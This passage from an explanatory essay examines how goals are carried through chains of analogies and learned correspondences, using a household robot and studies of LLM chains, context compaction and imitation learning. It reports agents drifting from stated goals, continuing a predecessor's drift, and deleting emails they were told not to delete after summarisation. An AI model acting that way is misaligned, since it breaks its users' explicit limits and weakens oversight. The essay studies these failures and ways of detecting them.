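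Checking more loops can show which map is wrong. With four rooms and a map between every pair, an error in the map between A and B makes the triangles ABC and ABD inconsistent but doesn't affect ACD or BCD. If only one map is wrong, it has to be the one between A and B, because that is the only map the two inconsistent triangles share.

*Sparse Quadratic Optimisation over the Stiefel Manifold with Application to Permutation Synchronisation* (2021) explains that matches are cycle-consistent exactly when they can be written as matches between each object and a single common list, called a universe. For the robot, the list might include cold storage, open storage and locked storage. Two places then match if they have the same entry, and every chain reduces to two steps, from a room to the list and from the list to another room. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, as with the properties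 in a determination rule.

### How a wrong goal can pass a loop test

Suppose the robot confuses the laboratory's cold store with its drying oven, both on the way from the kitchen and on the way back. The milk goes from the fridge to the drying oven and returns to the fridge, so the loop closes perfectly. In general, let α be the right map out, β the right map back, and h any invertible relabelling of the laboratory. If the robot uses hα on the way out and βh⁻¹ on the way back, the loop is

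(βh⁻¹)(hα) = βα.

A loop test carries a goal through a chain of analogies that ends where it began and checks whether the goal comes back unchanged. It can't detect a relabelling shared by every map into and out of a setting, because the maps out undo the relabelling that the maps in apply. Synchronisation can't repair this error either. A partial map that matches nothing also passes the test, because no goal comes back to the wrong place.

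The largest experiment with loops has a similar weakness. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models documents from 52 professional fields and asked for edits that a second instruction would reverse. For example, a model might split an account ledger by category and then merge it back. A model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score, so the researchers had another model judge whether each of 12,409 edits had been attempted. It classed 93.8% as attempted at least in part, but 16.7% as only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse.

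After ten round trips, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of a document's content, and all 19 models had lost an average of 50%. About 80% of the loss came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, rather than from gradual decline. Scores after the first round trip also didn't predict scores after the tenth. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after one round trip, but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten. If each trip had kept the same share as the first, both would have finished at about 40. Formulas such as 0.9¹⁰ therefore illustrate how losses can compound, but they are poor forecasts for a particular agent.

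### What passes along a chain of language models

In a transmission chain, as in the game of telephone, each participant receives only what the previous one passed on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps in which models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as how positive it is, from the same property of the original:

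final = I + s × original.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the property towards I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. The soft map above has the same form, with I = 0.1 and s = 0.8 for each step, so its attractor is 0.5, where the robot can no longer distinguish the places. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Because attraction is a consistent bias, a goal that each robot restates freely might drift towards how such robots usually describe tidying.

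Chains don't always drift, though. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on work briefs containing twelve facts. After six steps, a strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a small one kept 61% to 82%. Zeng also changed a name in the small model's messages at the third step, and the wrong name was still present at the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. These models only had to copy the content, whereas every step of an analogy transforms it. Zeng suggests that the severe losses in other studies arise when each stage has to make such a transformation.

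The closest experiment to a chain of analogies is *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026). Liu built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents in succession each played one life, in a new layout with the same rules, and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Nobody told them the goal, so the notes had to convey that too. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent with a full memory did in its fourth life. Chains of the other two models did worse.

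Liu then varied what the agents could see. These are one model's average scores in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where its chains lost the most:

| How the experience reaches the next life | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| The same agent remembers everything | 4.24 |

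Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and none came from changing the agent. These ten worlds were chosen for their large losses, so the effect is smaller on ordinary ones. Across all 56, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost. Liu explains that an observation no single agent can interpret doesn't get into the note, so a later agent can't combine it with its own observations. A household robot could lose an owner's odd remark about solvents in the same way.

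Prohibitions are especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in which an agent replaced its history with a summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover lost requirements from its unfinished work, but it can't recover lost prohibitions that way. Similarly, a person can see where the beakers go by looking at a tidy laboratory, but can't tell that solvents must never go there.

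Expressions of doubt can disappear just as quickly. In simulated office work, *EAIR* (2026) found that 137 of 146 first summaries dropped a manager's hedge. If a robot reports "this is the cold place" when its weight for that match is only 0.55, the next robot receives no sign that the match was barely more likely than not.

### Goal drift in agents

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift within a single agent. The agent managed a simulated share portfolio, instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while news and emails pushed it towards the other aim. The drift score compares how much of its budget the agent put into shares that suited its goal with how much it put there without pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with a briefly stated profit goal drifted by 0.51 to 0.93,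 and those with an emissions goal by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling them to pursue only the stated goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models resisted the same pressure almost completely over 30 steps. But when they took over a portfolio from an older model that had already drifted, several continued its mistakes. Some recognised the right goal and bought suitable shares with new money, yet kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. Most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where they had to order a queue of patients. Whether a model inherits drift therefore depends heavily on the setting.

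These experiments involve handing over work, not matching two different settings. They are still relevant because they show that a new agent can copy what the previous agent did even when the original goal stays in its instructions throughout.

Experiments with chains of reinforcement learners are even less similar. Perez and colleagues mention several studies of successive generations of such agents, but these studies are about accumulating knowledge and skill. The Keepaway agents, unlike the household robot, could also learn from rewards in the new game. Brown and Young's maze experiments are more similar, since their agents kept valuing features of a first goal after training on a second.

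### Keeping the original goal within reach

The robot could match every new setting directly with the kitchen. A chain of ten steps, each with an error of at most e, can accumulate a total error of up to 10e. A direct match has only one error, but it may be larger than 10e because a field station is more like a laboratory than a kitchen. As a compromise, the robot could use the laboratory to find the match but consult the original example and the owner's reasons at every step.

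In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requirements such as "don't send this file until security has approved it". They simulated repeated summarising within a single response, and 97.2% of the requirements lost their force, often because a summary still mentioned the missing approval but treated it as a formality. In a separate test with 64 handoff notes, restoring the full requirement reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

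However, repeating an instruction may not be enough. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any yet. It deleted no emails in 100 sessions before its history was summarised, but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. Restating the instruction reduced this to 13 sessions. The researchers also built a program that stores such instructions separately from the summary, which preserved over 90% of them in each of three other kinds of task.

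Limiting the length of the chain is simpler. If each step keeps 90% of the domain and the owner wants to keep at least 70%, the limit is three steps. But a short chain can still fail badly. In tests by Laban and colleagues, 6.5% of the best model's runs had a drop of at least 10 points in the first round trip, and 38.1% had one by the tenth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving each agent no more authority than the one before it. This limits what an agent can do with a wrong goal, though it doesn't make the goal more accurate.

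A person who corrects the goal every three steps keeps the error below about 3e, provided that they know the right answer. They need to compare the new goal with the original, because ten changes of 0.05 may each look harmless next to the previous version. They also need to correct the goal itself. When Sun and colleagues added a prompt to request human approval, forbidden actions fell to zero, but the damaged notes did not change and could still mislead the next agent without such a prompt.

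## How can one tell whether a learned correspondence carries the intended goal?

A person can correct a transferred goal only after noticing that it is wrong. Errors are harder to notice when a program has learned the correspondence, because nobody wrote the matches down. Researchers usually judge such a correspondence by whether a robot using it succeeds at a task, so the result depends on who decides what counts as success.

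### Learning the map from other tasks

Domain-adaptive imitation learning, a framework from 2020, uses tasks that people have demonstrated in two settings to learn a map between the settings, then applies the map to a new task. Suppose somebody has shown the household robot how to put away mugs and empty the bin in both the kitchen and the laboratory. From these proxy tasks, the robot learns which states and actions correspond, even if the demonstrations don't match moment by moment. It can then translate a kitchen demonstration of putting away milk for use in the laboratory, where nobody has shown it that task.

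The framework also calls two tasks alignable if either reduces to the other. One task reduces to another if some map of states and actions meets two conditions. Any action that the map sends to an optimal action must itself be optimal, and the state that follows it must map to the state that follows in the other task. This is a weaker requirement than an MDP homomorphism, which must also preserve rewards and transition probabilities for suboptimal actions.

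The robot can't check the definition for the milk, because it would need to know the best action in the laboratory. It can only check the proxy tasks and assume that a map which works for all of them will work for the new task. Adding a proxy task rules out more maps only if the maps disagree about it. Mugs and rubbish never go in the cold store, so a map that confuses the cold store with the drying oven could pass both of those tasks.

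The 2020 algorithm learns its map adversarially. One network translates behaviour, and another is trained to distinguish the translations from real behaviour. *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning* (2024) argues that methods of this kind lack a stable and reliable source of alignment. It also notes that walking cannot be translated perfectly between a robot with several legs and one with none. According to *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026), other methods avoid the need for paired data by matching whole distributions or by learning features that mean the same in both settings.

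*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) bounds a policy's imitation error in the target by its error in the source and a measure of misalignment. But the theorem applies when the same underlying states are seen through different observations, so the right action in each state stays the same, whereas in the laboratory it may change.

### Matching objects by purpose

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu) bases the map on what the person was trying to do. Suppose somebody shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A program that compares pictures may match the paintbrush to a dish scrubber, and one that compares words may match it to a toothbrush, but the person would want it matched to modelling clay.

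Their method uses a language model, GPT-4o, in three steps. First, the model compares the demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes and proposes a purpose, such as packing art supplies. Then it groups the training objects by what they have in common for that purpose. Finally, it matches each object in the new scene with a training object or labels it a distractor. Several new objects can match the same training object. The learned reward R stays fixed, and a new movement ξ gets the value R(f(ξ)), which is the pullback of R along the many-to-one map f.

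In simulation, a robot arm had to keep a mug of liquid away from things that water would damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack with either art supplies or reading material, and put either valuables or electronics in a drawer. The tests used more than 50 unseen objects. The main score was how often the transferred reward was higher for the movement that the person preferred out of two, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The paper plots the scores but doesn't tabulate them.

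The researchers also checked the matches directly, which is better evidence about the correspondence. They counted a false positive when the program matched an irrelevant object with a training object, as with the toothbrush, and a false negative when it labelled a relevant object a distractor. For the backpack and drawer, they added objects chosen to be confusing because of their names, their looks, or the several ways they could be grouped. GIFT made fewer errors of both kinds on these objects.

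The picture and word methods did badly even when the researchers used the right answers to set their thresholds. A paper ring resembles a diamond ring more than a laptop does, so no threshold accepts the laptop and rejects the paper ring. Without the inferred purpose, the same language model wrongly rejected many relevant objects, so the demonstrations helped.

Amin and colleagues then recreated two of the tasks with a real arm and inferred the purposes from that arm's demonstrations. Each trial had four possible movements, each with a different new object. GIFT favoured the clay over a scrubber, a toothbrush and a pepper grinder, and an iPhone over a paper ring, a clock and hand sanitiser.

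They also give an error bound. Let K be the similarity of two states, from 0 to 1, and suppose R differs between them by at most L(1 − K). Then

|R(f(ξ)) − R(ξ)| ≤ L Σ (1 − K(f(s), s)), with s running over the states in ξ.

This doesn't yet say anything about the person's goal. R(ξ) is the learned reward applied directly to the unfamiliar scene, and Amin and colleagues themselves warn that such values can be arbitrary. To get a guarantee about the goal, let R* be the reward the person has in mind. If R agrees with R* on the training states, and R* also differs by at most L(1 − K), then

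|R(f(s)) − R*(s)| = |R*(f(s)) − R*(s)| ≤ L(1 − K(f(s), s)).

The second assumption, a graded version of Davies and Russell's determination rule, requires states that are alike for the inferred purpose to have nearly the same value. If the language model infers the wrong purpose, K measures the wrong similarity and the guarantee may fail.

Amin and colleagues list the lack of any way to abstain as a limitation. Labelling the hazardous-waste drum a distractor would mean that it doesn't matter, not that its purpose is unknown. But a language model probably knows what a solvent cabinet is for, even though the kitchen has none. This general knowledge should help most with ordinary purposes like those in the experiments. An owner with an unusual rule, such as keeping one enzyme on the open shelf, would be a harder test.

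### Redrawing the scene

*ASPECT* transfers a policy instead of a reward. Its language model rewrites the scene's caption in terms of the source task, and a second network redraws the scene to match the new caption while keeping the layout. The old policy then acts on the redrawn picture. An agent trained to pick up a blue box can therefore fetch a yellow toy duck, because the picture it receives has a blue box where the duck is.

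The paper splits each state into a layout u and the identities v of the objects. Two tasks are analogous if some map Φ from target identities to source identities satisfies

R_T((u, v), a) = R_S((u, Φ(v)), a),

P_T((u′, v′) | (u, v), a) = P_S((u′, Φ(v′)) | (u, Φ(v)), a),

where T marks the target and S the source. Rewards and dynamics must both match exactly, so a laboratory door that sometimes sticks already breaks the definition.

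Unlike Ravindran's condition, the second equation doesn't sum the probabilities of merged states. Suppose a kitchen action always puts an item in the cupboard, and both the shelf and the cabinet map to the cupboard. The equation then requires the matching laboratory action to put the item on the shelf with probability 1 and in the cabinet with probability 1, which is impossible. Taken literally, the definition excludes such merging, but summing the probabilities would allow it.

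The paper also bounds the loss from imperfect redrawing by 2LQ_max ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest distance between a redrawn state and the ideal one, L limits how quickly the source policy changes between states, and Q_max is the largest absolute action value. The bound assumes that an exact analogy exists, so it doesn't cover the sticking door.

The experiments used a flat gridworld, a three-dimensional room seen from the agent's position, and a task of lifting fragile objects with the right force. These are average successes out of 10, over five random seeds:

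| Test | Original policy | ASPECT | Policy fully retrained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object, gridworld | 0.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| New object, room | 2.8 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| New combinations of shape and weight, lifting | 2.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| New object and new surroundings, room | 3.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| New object, with the old target now to be avoided, gridworld | 0.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| New object, with the old target now to be avoided, room | 2.8 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

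The last two rows are the most informative about goals. In the room, the agent had to fetch the duck and leave the blue box alone. The obvious match for that box is the blue box from training, and the original policy picked up the box in the room 8.2 times out of 10. ASPECT picked it up 0.2 times out of 10, because the language model redescribed it as the green ball that the agent had learned to avoid.

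However, the researchers told the language model in words what the new task was. The result shows that a correspondence can be built to suit a stated goal, whereas the household robot must get its goal from the correspondence. The researchers also generated the captions from a template filled with true object types and positions. Captions written by a vision-language model worked equally well, but that model received the true positions too, and the researchers had faulty captions rewritten or corrected. The redrawing sometimes failed when an object was very close, and sometimes left out the replacement object.

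### Goals shown by a different body

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could learn a goal that appeared only in videos of people. The robot's own data showed eggs going into cartons, while the human videos showed people sorting eggs by colour into two cartons. Without the videos, the robot put eggs in either carton at random and got 57% right. Adding the videos raised this to 78%. Since the robot could already handle eggs, most of the gain probably came from learning the goal.

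Scores also rose from 32% to 71% for tidying a spice rack and from 25% to 50% for tidying a dresser, both in an unfamiliar home, and from 53% to 63% for clearing a table with new objects. These tests changed the surroundings or the objects more than the goal. The benefit appeared only when the robot's earlier training had covered many scenes, tasks and robot bodies.

The correspondence was partial because the researchers matched the position of a person's hand with that of the robot's gripper but left out opening and closing, which the robot learned from robot data alone. They also labelled each step in the videos with a written description, so the videos didn't have to convey the goal by themselves.

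*Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) reports a similar test between robots. The target robot succeeded 48.6% of the time on tasks it had seen only in videos of other robots, and almost never when trained without those videos. In *TimeRewarder* (2025), an agent learned a reward from 20 human videos and one demonstration in its own setting for each of three tasks. Success rates were low with either source alone and much higher with both.

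Transferring what should happen may be easier than transferring how to move. *EgoWAM* (2026) reports that training a robot to copy human movements can make the robot perform worse, because it can't carry out some of them. The paper reports more success with training the robot to predict how scenes change.

Paired examples help too, especially when the robots' bodies differ. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) compares sets of demonstrations with and without matching examples from different robots. Varied data was enough for transfer to new camera angles and appearances, but transfer between different grippers required demonstrations of the same task, aligned step by step. Choosing data this way raised success by an average of 19% in simulation and 22.5% on real robots, compared with large unpaired datasets. The target robot still had 50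 demonstrations of its own, though none of the tested task or scene. The researchers consider transfer without any data from the target robot too difficult to be practical.

### When the robot marks its own work

All these results depend on a measure of success that doesn't come from the correspondence. The household robot has no such measure. If it learns to maximise R∘f and then reports how much R∘f it earned, a high score shows that it pursues the transferred goal well, whether or not that goal is the intended one.

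Suppose the kitchen goal is to put perishable things in the fridge and everything else in the cupboard. In the laboratory, the robot puts away 50 perishable samples, 40 beakers and 10 bottles of solvent. The open shelf and the locked cabinet both map to the cupboard, so the robot always chooses the shelf, which is nearer. But the owner wants the solvents in the cabinet.

| Map the robot uses | Success according to R∘f | Success according to the owner |
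|---|---|---|
| f, with the drying oven matched to the kitchen oven | 100% | 90% |
| The same map with the cold store and drying oven swapped | 100% | 40% |

The transferred reward can't distinguish the two maps, even though one of them ruins every sample. The walker that imitated a cheetah likewise earned a high pseudo-reward while moving backward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) translates an agent's observations into the expert's setting and rewards the agent when a model trained on expert videos assigns the result a high likelihood. A rising reward means that the agent's behaviour looks more like the expert's after translation. If the translation is wrong, the agent may be getting better at something other than the intended goal.

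Failure is ambiguous too, since a robot may have the right goal and pursue it badly. In *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning*, Goyal, Mooney and Niekum (2023) separated errors in the goal from errors in pursuing it. Their agent received a demonstration and a sentence about how the new task differed, such as "go to the opposite side of the wide table". One network predicted the new goal, another estimated the distance to it, and the agent earned rewards for getting closer. The researchers then replaced each network's output in turn with the true value. The table gives the number of successes as a percentage of the number achieved by an agent given both true values.

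| What the agent used | Moving furniture | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted goal, learned distance | 68% | 74% |
| True goal, learned distance | 95% | 107% |
| Predicted goal, true distance | 84% | 58% |

In navigation, supplying the true goal removed the whole shortfall, while supplying the true distance didn't help. With furniture, both helped, but the goal helped more. Someone who knows the right goal for a few test cases can run the same test on the household robot.

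### Choosing tests that could reveal a wrong goal

The most direct check is to try goals that weren't used to learn the map and have the owner judge the results. But even if the robot succeeds on all 20 goals chosen at random, it could still fail on up to about 14% of such goals (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to the kind of goals sampled, so success on 20 goals about mugs would not show whether the robot handles solvents correctly.

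A rival map can show which goals are worth testing. Let h be a second map that fits the robot's observations as well as f does. For a kitchen goal R, the two maps disagree at laboratory place x by

D(x) = |R(f(x)) − R(h(x))|.

Let h be f with the cold store and drying oven swapped. If the goal is to leave every door closed, D is 0 everywhere, so a robot that starts out considering the two maps equally likely should still consider them equally likely after passing 20 tests with doors. If the goal is to keep milk fresh, and milk in the fridge scores 1 while milk in the oven scores 0, D is 1 at the cold store and the drying oven. One correct answer about the cold store, from a person who is right 95% of the time, then raises the probability of the correct map from 50% to 95%.

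The robot can look for rival maps by training again with different random seeds, or by applying the symmetries of the kitchen description to its own map. Comparing the maps can't reveal an error that they all share. For example, f and h both send the shelf and the cabinet to the cupboard, so comparing them would never reveal the error involving the solvents.

To find that error, the owner can inspect the places that f merges. There is only one such pair, the shelf and the cabinet, so the robot can ask, "Is there anything here that belongs in one of these but not the other?", preferably while showing the owner a list of what the laboratory stores. If a fibre has k places, comparing one of them with each of the others takes k − 1 questions. Checking items at random is slower. One item in ten is a solvent, so five random items have a 59% chance of including none, and it takes 29 to have a 95%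 chance of including at least one. Even if the owner never cares about the difference between merged places, they could all be matched to the wrong place in the kitchen. Once the solvents have been dealt with, the swapped map passes the check on merged places as easily as f does.

At the edge of the domain, the owner needs to test both places that have a counterpart and places that don't. Otherwise, a map that matches nothing would look perfect. GIFT's evaluation combines the two kinds of error in an F1 score, which is

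2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false positives + false negatives).

Of the original five laboratory places, only the drum has no counterpart. A map that matches all five has four correct matches and one false positive, so it scores 8/9 ≈ 0.89. A map that leaves out both the drum and the cabinet has three correct matches and one false negative, so it scores 6/7 ≈ 0.86. The first map scores higher, although the owner may much prefer a robot that asks one unnecessary question about the cabinet to one that wrongly matches the drum. It is therefore more useful to report the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, as Amin and colleagues do for their confusing objects.
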